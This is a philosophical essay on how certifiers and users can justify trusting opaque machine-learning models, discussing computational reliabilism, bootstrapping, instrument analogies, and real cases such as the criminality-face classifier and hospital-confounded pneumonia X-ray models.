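Under computational reliabilism, the user needs no reasons, but somebody still has to identify the indicators. Durán usually assigns this work to "the relevant community", which sets the acceptable margin of error and debates the results.

This division of labour is reasonable, and in one respect a community judges better than any user could. In the scanner example, the radiologist, the engineer and the statistician each know something the others don't, and none of them need be the doctor who reads the output. She can depend on them as she depends on a blood laboratory. However, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg has argued that a listener who does everything right can still end up with an unjustified belief if the speaker's own observation was not quite reliable enough. Likewise, if the experts chose poor tests, the doctor's beliefs may be unjustified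 through no fault of hers.

A case from Goldman seems to show that the experts can judge reliability without insight into the process. Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots, using roughly the same technique each time. He cannot describe in detail how she grips the ball or picks her angle, but he can justifiably conclude that her technique is fairly reliable. The case is persuasive partly because Henry's task is easy. He can see whether the ball goes in, and Geraldine keeps shooting at the same kind of hoop in the same gym. Someone certifying a medical model, by contrast, may have to find out by other means which patients were really ill, and wants to know how the model will perform in hospitals where nobody has observed it.

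### Rare but serious errors

Durán's 2025 article describes part of the community's work in detail by asking what should happen to a verdict of reliability after a terrible mistake. Humphreys raised the problem in a 2020 talk, where he called such mistakes statistically insignificant but serious errors. Suppose a face-recognition system used by police has identified the right suspect many times and then picks out an innocent person. One mistake hardly changes its success rate, but Humphreys thinks we must still withdraw our verdict that the system is reliable, because the quality of outputs matters as well as their frequency.

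Durán's real example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. Its guidance software included modules from Ariane 4, and the engineers had not adequately checked whether those modules suited the new rocket's flight. About 37 seconds after launch, the software tried to convert a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer. The number was too large, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. The software had worked on the Ariane 4 flights and in the Ariane 5 tests, so someone who only counted successes would have called it reliable before the launch.

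A factory example supports Humphreys's distrust of success rates. Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, imagines a company in which exactly one widget in a thousand is defective. Smith stamps every widget "OK" while playing video games. Jones tests each one with a detector and gets 0.3 per cent of them wrong. Out of a million widgets, Smith makes 1,000 mistakes and Jones makes 3,000, so Smith has the better record. But Smith lets all 1,000 defective widgets reach customers, and Jones lets through only three. Adler argues that Jones can know that a widget is sound and Smith cannot, since Smith would have stamped it "OK" even if it were defective. A program that declared every patient healthy would have the same success rate as Smith when screening for a disease that affects one person in a thousand.

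Durán agrees that these errors are a real challenge, but he thinks it is wrong to withdraw the verdict of reliability after every one. All algorithms err, and demanding no serious errors is close to demanding certainty. He would rather ask what was wrong with the reliability indicators. An indicator may have been inadequate because it held only in certain circumstances, it may have been incorrect from the start, or the one that would have warned people may have been missing. He proposes a condition for each case.

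These conditions apply only after somebody has recognised an error as serious. Humphreys does not say how to recognise one, and Durán assumes that the community can. That assumption is fair for the face-recognition case, because no one needs to look inside the software to see that accusing an innocent person is serious.

Durán also uses a test to set aside random errors, such as a one-off hardware fault. If the algorithm makes the same error when rerun under similar conditions, the error is probably systematic. This works for hardware faults, but it is little help with a trained classifier, which normally gives the same answer for the same image. Nearly all its misdiagnoses will count as systematic, whether they come from a deep flaw or an unusually difficult X-ray.

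### Masks, defeaters and pet prescriptions

Durán's example of inadequate indicators is a face-recognition system that measures the distances between the eyes, nose, mouth and jawline. The method is well established, and the system's makers specify that nothing may cover the face. When people start wearing surgical masks during a pandemic, the system begins to misidentify travellers at a border. Under Durán's condition of conditional reliability, an indicator supports the system in a new setting only if the methods and standards behind it are reliable there too. If they aren't, people should suspend judgment until the masks come off or developers bring in a method that can handle covered faces. Durán compares this to eyesight, which is good for spotting a barn on a clear day but poor in fog.

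Suspending the verdict is more sensible than discarding a good system, but somebody must notice that the setting has changed in a way that matters. This is easy with masks, since anyone can see them and the developers know that they wrote the method to measure the mouth. But a border post might also install new cameras, and people can't tell from the condition whether that matters. The condition requires them to check whether the method is reliable in the new setting, which is what they wanted to find out. If a network had learned to recognise faces from examples, no developer could look up which parts of the face it relied on, though a cautious one could photograph volunteers with the new cameras and test whether the system still worked.

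The anti-defeat clause, which covers incorrect indicators, requires more of the judge. S may keep an indicator unless another one is "epistemically available to S" and using it would make S stop believing the output. Durán applies the clause to someone who trusts a criminal-face classifier like Wu and Zhang's because it measures features such as the curve of the mouth. An indicator that excludes facial traits and draws on social, psychological and economic theories of crime defeats the one based on facial features, so S must revise her view.

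Much depends on what "available" means. Before the Ariane launch, engineers could have formally verified the software, which means proving mathematically that it meets its specification, and Durán says this would have revealed the fault. On a wider reading, it is enough that the method existed, so the engineers had no warrant for trusting the software even before the launch. On a narrower reading, somebody must already have thought of applying the method, so the engineers were warranted until the rocket failed. The narrower reading also lets a certifier protect her verdict by not looking hard for problems. The scanner model raises the same question, because the hospitals' files held all the data for a table of scanners and diseases, but nobody had made the table. I think the wider reading is better for certifiers, whose job is to look, and the narrower one is fairer to users.

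Applying the clause also requires somebody to compare indicators. As worded, the clause concerns only what S would believe if she used the alternative, so even a worthless indicator would defeat a good one if it led her not to believe the output. Durán's explanation prevents this by also requiring S to find that the alternative accounts better for reliability. Critics say nobody can compare the worth of indicators without understanding the model, but in the crime example, knowledge of crime is enough.

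Goldman had proposed a very similar condition for ordinary beliefs. One of the objections the Stanford Encyclopedia lists is that such conditions have trouble when the defeater is itself defeated. Durán anticipates this and adds that a replacement indicator must not be defeated by a further one. This deals with the structure of the problem but gives the judge another comparison to make.

NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, is the example of a missing indicator. It wrongly marked a patient, Kathryn, as shopping around for drugs because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Nobody had checked for this when assessing the system. Durán says a missing indicator involves a kind of ignorance, so technical remedies do not help much. He proposes giving more weight to the indicators he groups under social construction. Debate and scientific scrutiny can then take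 precedence over other indicators, and a community may overrule an earlier verdict that a system is reliable or unreliable. In Kathryn's case, physicians should have compared the score with her medical history.

He recommends checking outputs only in critical cases, such as when the system flags a patient, because checking every output would defeat the purpose of an algorithm. This would have helped Kathryn, but it would not help a patient whom the system wrongly scores as safe, since no one would have a reason to check her. If physicians check only flagged patients, they will gradually learn about the false alarms but not about the missed cases.

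The NarxCare case nevertheless gives defenders some support. People could discover what went wrong without following the system's calculations, as long as they knew that the score drew on prescription records and that vets write prescriptions in the owner's name. A community that included a few vets or pet owners might have known both facts before Kathryn suffered.

### A track record made of the instrument's own readings

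A natural way for a community to support its verdict is to cite the model's record, but a record is evidence only if people check the outputs against something else. A well-known objection to reliabilism is that it cannot explain why. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, sets out the example, which comes from Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne's petrol gauge is reliable, but she has no reason to think so. She reasons as follows:

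1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge was right this time.
4. The gauge has been right on every one of many occasions. (She repeats the first three steps each time she drives.)
5. So the gauge is reliable.

Each step seems acceptable to a reliabilist. Roxanne's eyesight and the gauge are both reliable, and so are deducing a consequence and generalising from a long record. Yet she has not learned whether the gauge is reliable, because she never checked the fuel level in any other way. Philosophers call her procedure bootstrapping.

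Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, explains why testing a source against its own readings is worthless. He imagines testing his colour vision by looking at cards that someone holds up. The first looks red, so he concludes that it is red and that his eyes worked. He knows before he starts that every card will confirm his eyesight, so he can't learn anything from the test. A man to whom red things always look green would pass it too. A perfect record is as probable with a broken gauge as with a sound one, so the ratio that measured a test's weight for the two classifiers is 1 here.

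No hospital would test a classifier this crudely, but one could come close by accident. Suppose a hospital compares its classifier's outputs with the diagnoses in its patients' files, and the doctors wrote those diagnoses after seeing the outputs. If they always followed the classifier, the scanner model would have a perfect record. If they usually followed it, its record would still look better than it should. To discount such a record, a certifier has to know how the diagnoses got into the files, but not how the classifier works.

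Reliabilists have a good answer to the charge that Roxanne's reasoning is justified on their theory. Briesen argues that bootstrapping is an unreliable process. Someone who applied it to a hundred gauges, fifty of them broken, would conclude that all hundred were reliable and be wrong about fifty, so beliefs formed this way are unjustified by the reliabilist's own standard. Vogel objected that a chain of reliable steps cannot be unreliable as a whole. Jonathan Weisberg replied that Roxanne's last step goes wrong because it draws more support from her intermediate conclusions about the tank than the readings alone could give.

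Cohen objects that if Weisberg's rule were applied consistently, someone could know that a card looks red and is red but could not conclude that its apparent colour matches its real one. He also thinks the problem affects any theory, not just reliabilism, on which people can trust a source before they have reason to think it reliable. Theories that rule this out have trouble explaining how anyone could start trusting a source. Another proposal rules out tests that could never have counted against the hypothesis, which Titelbaum discusses in *Tell Me You Love Me* as "no-lose" epistemology. On all of these diagnoses, Roxanne should have used the dipstick.

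### Where users and certifiers part

Briesen admits that his answer makes it harder for reliabilists to resist a sceptic who claims only that we are not justified in believing that our beliefs about the world are justified, because the usual reply relies on circular reasoning like Roxanne's. They can still resist a sceptic who claims that the beliefs themselves are unjustified, since reliable processes may well have produced them. Briesen considers this weakness acceptable, and for a general theory of justified belief it may be. With opaque models, though, some people have the job of establishing that other people's beliefs will be justified, and they cannot set that question aside.

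According to the externalist reply, an ordinary user can be justified in believing a model's outputs without knowing what a reliability indicator is, provided the model is reliable and nothing has given her reason to doubt it. The demand that every doctor understand her software is therefore unfounded. But this reply covers only belief, and using a model on patients may also need a moral justification. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* locates that justification in the human procedures around the model's outputs, which hospitals usually set up rather than individual doctors.

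The doctor can also lose this protection. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Alice sees a red vase in good light, but a friend then tells her that it is a white vase under red lamps. She is no longer justified in believing that it is red, even if the friend is mistaken. Similarly, if a colleague tells the doctor that her classifier only recognises the scanner, she has a reason to doubt every diagnosis. If she has never checked the classifier's answers independently, she cannot settle the matter by appealing to her own success with it, and has to ask the people who certified it.

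A certifier cannot give the same answer, that the model's outputs are justified provided that the model is reliable, because the doctor is asking whether it is reliable. The certifier has to say which tests she ran, why she chose them and what they would have shown if the colleague were right. The objection that such choices require insight into the model therefore applies fully to her, and the externalist reply does not help her answer it.

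## Second reply: knowledge of the subject matter is enough

A certifier has to give reasons for trusting a model, but those reasons may all come from her knowledge of its subject matter. A radiologist who tests a lung classifier knows what pneumonia looks like, which illnesses resemble it, and how to check for it by other means. If that is enough to choose the tests and interpret the results, she can do her job without knowing how the network computes. Durán holds a version of this view. He points out that physicians, chemists and biologists help develop systems like BenevolentAI and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, while having "little to no idea" of how developers implement the key features. He still considers their expertise crucial for assessing reliability.

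### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The best-known defence of this reply comes from medicine. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, discusses an old demand that expert systems, which are programs that give specialist advice, justify each recommendation by the principles of their field. To meet this demand, the system or the expert relying on it must base a finding on a "domain model" of the causes at work and on "domain principles" for applying that knowledge.

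London replies that doctors often can't meet this standard themselves. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still can't fully explain why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. Eric Topol, a cardiologist, makes the same point about electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression. London concludes, crediting Aristotle with the idea, that when people know little about causes, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and check that it is accurate.

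Causal explanations can also mislead. Doctors once noticed that patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed reasonable to prescribe drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died, against 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The account of the mechanism was plausible, but the treatment was harmful, and researchers discovered this by counting deaths.

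Researchers running a randomised trial don't have to list the rival explanations in advance. They decide by chance which patients get the treatment, so any other cause of death, including causes nobody has thought of, is on average equally common in both groups. An accuracy score on stored X-rays lacks this protection, because nobody assigned patients to scanners by chance.

Hospitals could run a randomised trial of a model, though, assigning patients by chance to doctors who use it or doctors who don't, and comparing how the patients fare. At the hospital with only portable scanners, the scanner model would classify everybody as ill. The trial would show that the model was useless there, even if it relied on an unrecorded compression setting that no one had considered. The model might well pass a trial at the original hospitals, where it does give the right answer nine times in ten.

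But nobody repeats a trial in every hospital. Doctors rely on aspirin trials from other countries because they know that human bodies respond to the drug in much the same way everywhere. Knowledge of lungs doesn't give them similar assurance about a model, which may depend on how a hospital takes and stores its images. Even with drugs, the assumption can fail. Studies in the early 1980s linked giving aspirin to feverish children with Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness of the liver and brain. Researchers found the link without knowing the mechanism, by comparing children who had the syndrome with children who had similar infections without it, but by then doctors had been giving feverish children aspirin for decades.

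London's argument is therefore strong for models that hospitals have tested on patients and weaker for models that developers have tested only on stored data. It is also easier to accept when a doctor reviews the output. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

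### Adequate for which purpose?

Testing a model on its subject requires a standard for passing. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher Wendy Parker argues that scientists should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Adequacy depends on how well the model represents its target and on whether it suits its users, their method and the circumstances. A lung classifier might be adequate for deciding which X-rays a radiologist reads first but inadequate for deciding which patients to send home.

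Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well although it was wrong about how they move. Durán takes this to show that accuracy cannot establish scientific merit. By Parker's standard, the model was adequate for finding a planet in the sky but not for explaining its path. Astronomers could establish its adequacy for finding planets by checking its predictions against the sky. Similarly, the model that scored asthma patients as low risk was adequate for predicting deaths under the usual treatment but not for choosing whom to treat.

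Duede says that several ways of evaluating models, including Parker's, all require a transparent model. That seems too strong. A hospital can examine its patients to find out whether a classifier ranks the sickest first. Duede himself accepts that opacity does not matter where scientists can verify the outputs independently. Transparency becomes relevant when somebody wants to know whether the model will be adequate for patients nobody has examined.

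In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, first published in 2019, Emily Sullivan argues that what usually limits how much scientists can learn about the world from a complex model is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to its target. She thinks opacity matters much less. Her example of a well-supported link is a network that classifies photographs of skin. Dermatologists already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the photographs contain relevant information for the network to find.

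Her unfavourable example is a network that Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained to guess people's sexual orientation from their photographs on a dating site. No established science connects the structure of a face with sexual orientation, and a complete account of the network's weights would not supply that evidence. An article in Communications of the ACM suggests that a study of this kind may have merely picked up how users of such sites present themselves. Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017), written for a university course on misleading uses of data, discusses Kosinski's work and concludes that critics need not always understand an algorithm's technical details to fault its use.

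Sullivan's argument supports the second reply, but it concerns understanding a phenomenon, not judging reliability. Evidence linking moles to cancer doesn't show that a given network relies on the moles. Dermatologists often place a ruler beside a mole that worries them, and the developers of one skin classifier found that it was more likely to label a mole cancerous when the picture included a ruler. Sullivan does want some general indication of which features a network responds to, though she doesn't ask how it computes with them.

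### Judging a face classifier from criminology

The network that Wu and Zhang trained to sort faces into criminals and non-criminals seems to be an ideal case for the second reply, because critics rejected it without examining its weights. Its performance looked good. Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, put the share of faces it classified correctly at 89.51 per cent, lower than the 95 per cent that Durán gives. A program that called everyone a non-criminal would have scored about 61 per cent, since 1,126 of the 1,856 photographs showed non-criminals. (The other 730 showed criminals, although the numbers given for violent and non-violent offenders, 235 and 536, add up to 771.)

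The network's accuracy differs from the chance that a man it labels a criminal is one. Wu and Zhang calculated this chance to calm their critics. They assumed that 0.36 per cent of Chinese men are criminals, and that the network flags 89 per cent of criminals and 7 per cent of everyone else. Out of 100,000 men, 360 would be criminals, and the network would flag about 320 of them, along with about 6,975 of the 99,640 others. A flagged man would have a 4.39 per cent chance of being a criminal (320 out of 7,295). This calculation requires no insight into the network, but it assumes that the network would have the same error rates for men in general as for the men in the photographs, which the critics doubt.

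Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, share Durán's view that criminality depends on laws and circumstances. They illustrate it with five photographs of one man, taken before he has ever thought of crime, after he has decided to commit one, after he has committed it, while he is in prison and after his release. A developer who labels all five "criminal" must believe that people are born criminals and that it shows in their faces. If she starts using the label at the second or third photograph, she must believe that deciding to commit a crime or committing it changes a man's face, and if she starts at the fourth, that a conviction does. Laws also differ between places, so the same marijuana smoker could need a different label after crossing a state border.

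These arguments give excellent reasons to disbelieve the network's outputs, and they rely only on knowledge of crime. But they don't explain how a network could classify nearly nine in ten faces correctly if faces carry no information about crime. Critics found the likely explanation by looking at the photographs.

Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning* offers two explanations. The first is that the two sets of photographs came from different sources. The criminals' were identity pictures supplied by the police, while the non-criminals' came from websites, where people or their employers had presumably chosen flattering ones. The second is that the network may have learned who gets convicted instead of who commits crimes, since some studies have found that juries are more likely to convict unattractive defendants.

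The same case study suggests that the network was detecting smiles. Wu and Zhang had found that, on average, criminals' upper lips were 19.6 per cent more curved than non-criminals' and the angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth was 23.4 per cent smaller (these figures are from their table; their text swaps them). Smiling straightens the upper lip and moves the corners of the mouth apart, so the difference would appear if the non-criminals were the ones smiling. Wu and Zhang's published sample faces and composite pictures fit this explanation.

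Wu and Zhang answered that they had controlled for smiles, and that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the composites, only faces that looked more relaxed. They also pointed out that the network was still right about 77 per cent of the time after they added noise to the images to mask any traces left by different cameras. But a smile or a relaxed expression is still visible in a noisy picture. They conceded that they had not been able to control for social class, and that treating a conviction as proof of criminality was "a serious oversight".

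Nobody has settled whether the network used smiles, and the critics didn't need to. As Bowyer and colleagues argue, every criminal's photograph came from one kind of source and every non-criminal's from another, so any systematic difference between the sources would separate the two groups perfectly. To show how easily this happens, they trained a simple classifier that used only the directions of edges on 1,721 police mugshots and 1,721 photographs from the web. It told the two collections apart 95.86 per cent of the time on images it had not seen. They then gave it 689 photographs from a third collection, whose subjects they expected to include almost no convicts, and it labelled 63 per cent of them criminal. The experiment imitated a different study, by Hashemi and Hall, so it shows how a high score can arise, but not what Wu and Zhang's network did.

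This case supports the second reply only for rejecting a classifier, not for accepting one. Rejecting the classifier took only one plausible rival explanation that Wu and Zhang's checks had not excluded. Accepting a classifier requires reasons to think that no serious rival remains, and knowledge of crime would not have given a judge those reasons. Bowyer and colleagues suggest that they might be persuaded by tests on photographs of identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or of two similar-looking people cropped from the same group picture. Both designs remove differences between sources.

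The critics also knew more than criminology. Their diagnosis depended on knowing where the training photographs came from. Without that, they could have rejected the outputs but not explained the high score. Such knowledge matters more with a lung or skin classifier. The images do contain signs of the disease, so doctors have no general reason to reject the classifier and have to find out whether the network uses those signs or something else.

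### Galileo's telescope

Defenders can also point to instruments that scientists trusted before they understood them. Duede notes that people used thermometers because they saw that mercury's expansion matched temperature, that alchemists tested acids with litmus centuries before anyone had the concept of pH, and that Galileo kept improving his telescopes although the optics of his time could not explain refraction.

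The telescope is the most instructive of these cases because Galileo's contemporaries disputed whether it was reliable. In August 1609 he showed Venetian senators ships that were too far away to see with the naked eye. They could check the instrument by waiting for the ships to arrive. The following January he saw small lights beside Jupiter that changed position from night to night. He concluded that the planet had four moons, but nobody could travel there to check.

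In *Against Method* (1975), the philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that the telescope's success on earth did not justify trusting it in the sky. People knew from experience what ships and towers look like, so they could recognise the telescope's distortions and allow for them, but nobody knew how a planet should look from close by. Many scholars also believed that the heavens were made of a different kind of matter, and Galileo had no adequate theory of optics to answer them with. Feyerabend quotes Martin Horky, who attended Galileo's demonstration of the telescope in Bologna in April 1610 and reported that it worked wonderfully on earth but was deceptive when pointed at the sky, where it made some stars look double.

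Kepler published a theory of how telescopes form images in 1611, but astronomers had good reasons before that to think Jupiter's four moons were real. A flaw in the lenses should have put little lights beside every bright object, but Galileo saw them only beside Jupiter. The moons moved regularly enough for him to publish their periods in 1612. Other people saw them too, including Jesuit astronomers in Rome, who had their own telescopes.

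The philosopher Alan Chalmers has defended Galileo on one of Feyerabend's main examples, the apparent sizes of Mars and Venus. According to Copernicus's theory, both planets should look much larger at some times than at others. People could see this through a telescope but not with the naked eye. Galileo had reason to blame the eye, because a small bright light looks larger than it is against a dark background, as a distant torch does at night. The effect weakens when people look at Venus in daylight. This argument requires some familiarity with lights and eyes but no theory of lenses.

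So the astronomers could answer the objection from what they knew about the sky and about ordinary seeing. They did have a hypothesis about how the telescope might be going wrong, which is all the weakest version of the objection requires. They were also lucky that a flaw in a lens affects whatever people look at through it, so an observer can test for one by pointing the telescope at another star. A network can be right about one X-ray and wrong about another that looks much the same to a radiologist, so she learns less about the next image from checking one.

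### The microscope

Ian Hacking considered the same question about microscopes in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) and argued that people need theory to make a microscope but not to use one. Biologists believe what they see partly because they can act on it. For example, they can inject fluid into a cell and watch the needle go through the cell wall and the cell swell. They can also test the microscope on things whose structure they already know. A technician draws a grid with a letter in each square, shrinks it photographically until the squares are too small to see, and deposits metal on the lines. Under the microscope, the grid and letters look as she drew them.

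Hacking also argues from agreement between instruments. An electron microscope shows small dark spots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. These might be artefacts of the instrument. But when biologists place the platelets on a lettered grid and look at them with a fluorescence microscope, which uses light, they see spots in the same places. Suppose that each instrument produced five false spots at random in an area of 100 squares, with no more than one in a square. The chance of the two pictures matching would be one in 75,287,520. Hacking thought it would be preposterous to put such a match down to coincidence.

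This calculation works only if the two instruments make their mistakes independently. Hacking could say that they do because one uses electrons and the other uses light, which is a fact about how the instruments work, though a very general one. We can't assume the same of two networks trained on the same X-rays. Both might have learned to recognise the scanner, and then they would agree at every hospital, however wrong they were. Someone who knows the training data can see this danger. A better counterpart to Hacking's second microscope would be a test that doesn't use the X-rays, such as growing bacteria from the patient's lungs.

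Chalmers thinks that some microscope observations need much more theory than Hacking's examples suggest. In a 2003 article, he examined the work of Peter Hirsch and his colleagues, who in 1956 used an electron microscope to photograph dislocations, which are faults in the regular arrangement of atoms in a metal. The photographs showed dark lines, and only a theory of how crystals scatter electrons could connect the lines with the faults. But the researchers didn't have to establish that theory first. They saw the lines move through the metal as dislocations should, which supported the theory of the instrument and the theory of dislocations together. Knowledge of the target can therefore help people confirm an account of the instrument. But Hirsch's team had such an account to confirm, and nobody has a comparable one for a large trained network.

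### Physical processes, procedures and learned functions

It is too simple to answer the analogy with instruments by saying that people built instruments from theory, while a network gets its rules from training. The early telescope, the thermometer and litmus paper all worked for people who lacked the relevant theory. Duede gives a better answer by distinguishing two grounds for trusting an instrument.

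Some instruments rely on a physical process. In a Geiger counter, a particle of radiation passing through a gas in an electric field knocks an electron loose, that electron knocks others loose, and the device registers the resulting charge. Users don't need to understand this process, but they need good reason to think that some continuous physical process connects the radiation to the reading. Once they have established the conditions in which the counter works, they can rely on that process to produce the reading.

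Other instruments, such as simulations, rely on a procedure. Scientists trust a simulation of a double pendulum because they know which mathematical principles the program applies and when those principles hold. Nobody checks every step, but in principle someone could do the calculation by hand and justify each step.

According to Duede, a trained network fits neither description. It turns inputs into outputs by a mathematical function, so no law of nature guarantees its behaviour. People know the arithmetic but not what general rules, if any, it carries out, so they cannot defend those rules as they would a method of numerical approximation. He also rejects a comparison with human experts. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word because other mathematicians have checked the proof, but nobody can check a network's reasons, if it has any.

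Duede's distinction between physical processes and functions is not enough to support the argument on its own. An X-ray classifier is also at the end of a physical chain, from the patient's lungs through the scanner to the computer. The last step is as regular as the expansion of mercury, since the same image normally produces the same answer. The important difference is in what justifies generalizing from tested cases to untested ones. Someone who has checked a thermometer at 20 and 30 degrees can trust it at 25 because mercury expands smoothly. A radiologist has no similar reason to expect that a network which is right about two X-rays will be right about a third that looks to her like something in between. As Duede points out, developers often obtain several networks with equally good test scores that behave very differently in use.

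Defenders can answer that random sampling also justifies conclusions about untested cases and needs no theory of the instrument. If a classifier is right about 900 of 1,000 patients chosen at random from some population, its accuracy in that population is probably between about 88 and 92 per cent, however it works internally. This reply is sound for the population sampled, but Duede questions whether the sample contains enough unusual cases. A sample of 1,000 has about a 37 per cent chance of missing a kind of patient who makes up one in a thousand, and some fields have so many kinds of rare case that people often meet one.

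### What the judge needs to know about the subject

The second reply makes two assumptions. One is that the judge knows the target well, and knows it independently of the model. London's examples meet this condition because doctors can count deaths and ask patients about pain. The critics of the face classifier met it too. The reply doesn't help a judge who can't tell whether an answer is right, as may happen when a system knows more than she does.

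The other assumption is that the model's faults show up as errors about the target that the judge can recognise. They often do, and the kind of error can suggest what the fault is. If a model examines lungs, the signs of disease it misses should mostly be faint. But the scanner model misses advanced pneumonia as readily as early pneumonia if the X-ray came from a fixed scanner. A radiologist who reviews its 50 missed cases will find some that no competent doctor would miss, and her knowledge of lungs is enough to make her suspect that the model is not looking at them.

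The radiologist can miss a subtler fault. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 test images are clear and 200 are doubtful, and that in both groups nine out of ten diseased images come from portable scanners and nine out of ten healthy ones from fixed scanners. A model that does not use the scanner type gets the clear images right and guesses at the doubtful ones, so it is right on about 800 + 100 = 900 images. A second model also gets the clear images right but uses the scanner type to decide the doubtful ones, so it is right on about 800 + 180 = 980. The second model looks better, and its roughly 20 mistakes are all on images that she finds difficult too.

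If the share of doubtful images is the same at the hospital with only portable scanners, the honest model is still right about 900 patients in 1,000. The second model calls all 200 doubtful patients ill. If 10 per cent of them are ill, it is right about those 20 and about 820 patients in all. The second model's 20 mistakes in the original test contained a clue, because every missed patient had a fixed X-ray and every false alarm a portable one. But the radiologist would have seen this only if she had sorted the mistakes by scanner, and nothing in the lungs would have prompted her to do that.

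## Which tests and which perturbations matter

We can always invent a fault that a given expert would miss, so the example of the radiologist who never sorts her mistakes by scanner shows that knowledge of the target can fail, but not how often it does. Researchers have published several real cases of models that scored well but had a serious fault, and their reports usually explain what made them look for it.

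### What a held-out test proves

Most evaluations start with a held-out test. Developers set some labelled cases aside before training and later compare the model's answers with the labels. Suppose the model gets all n of them right. It may still make mistakes, because a model with error rate p gets n independent cases right with probability (1 − p)^n, which can be high when p is small. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a perfect score would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

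(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate, is about 3/n. If a model reads 300 X-rays without a mistake, the bound is 1 error in 100, and after 3,000 it is 1 in 1,000.

A tester can use this bound without knowing anything about the model, as computational reliabilism implies. But the cases must be independent, and several X-rays of one patient are not. The cases must also be a random sample of the population in which people will use the model. Photographs from one city's clinics support a bound only for those clinics.

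The bound also covers only the average error rate across patients. If ten of the 300 patients have dark skin and the model is right about all ten, its error rate for dark-skinned patients could still be as high as 26 per cent. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30 per cent, but it is too rough for so few cases.) A certifier who cares about particular groups of patients, or about other hospitals, has to decide which further tests to run.

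### Equal scores, different models

Those further tests matter because models with the same held-out score can behave very differently on other data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Which of them it returns is more or less arbitrary.

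In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On the standard test, their average accuracy was about 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as much. The copies that did slightly better on the standard test were not reliably better on the pixelated one. Any two copies disagreed on about 24.5 per cent of ordinary pictures of certain objects, and on about 50.9 per cent of pictures showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings.

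D'Amour and colleagues did the same with two medical systems. They made ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting values for the last stage of training. The versions' scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two versions were similarly calibrated on the familiar cameras but quite differently calibrated on the new one. Ten versions of a skin classifier likewise varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. Only one of these differences was statistically significant (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues call that analysis exploratory.

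D'Amour and colleagues could choose these tests without needing to look at the model's weights. They knew that clinics in poorly served areas use many kinds of camera and that skin conditions look different on different skin, which are facts about the target and the places where people would use the model. The only fact they needed about the training data was which camera was missing from it.

The experiment is a bigger problem for people who rely on documentation. The ten retina models had the same data, objective and design, so a record of how they were made would be identical for all ten. A certifier could not tell from the record which model she had, so she has to test the finished model, and test it again if the developers retrain it. For the same reason, the success of similar models, which Durán and Formanek count as an indicator of reliability, is weaker evidence than it seems.

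Documentation is more useful for faults that any accurate model would learn from the data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a study by Winkler and others of a skin classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the moles they thought cancerous, so the ink helped predict the diagnosis, and any model that made the best use of the photographs would have used it. Someone who had seen the training photographs could have predicted this before training. Looking at training photographs would not have shown which of ten equally good retina models would perform poorly with a new camera.

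### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The scanner model in the two-classifier example closely resembles a real case. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the United States and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the networks on new patients from both places and on X-rays from Indiana. They kept each patient's X-rays in the same split of the data, which matters because the NIH collection has 112,120 X-rays of only 30,805 patients.

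Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospitals, Mount Sinai and the NIH. On new patients from both hospitals together, its area under the curve was 0.931, higher than on patients from Mount Sinai (0.805) or the NIH (0.733) alone. It scored 0.815 on patients from Indiana. The combined score was higher because the two hospitals had different rates of pneumonia. About 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would score 0.861 on the combined group. Zech and colleagues added this calculation only after outside reviewers had read their analysis.

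Zech and colleagues then trained another network to name the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right about 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because the rest of the image also identified the hospital. When they divided each image into 49 regions, on average about 36 were each enough on their own to identify the NIH with at least 95 per cent certainty.

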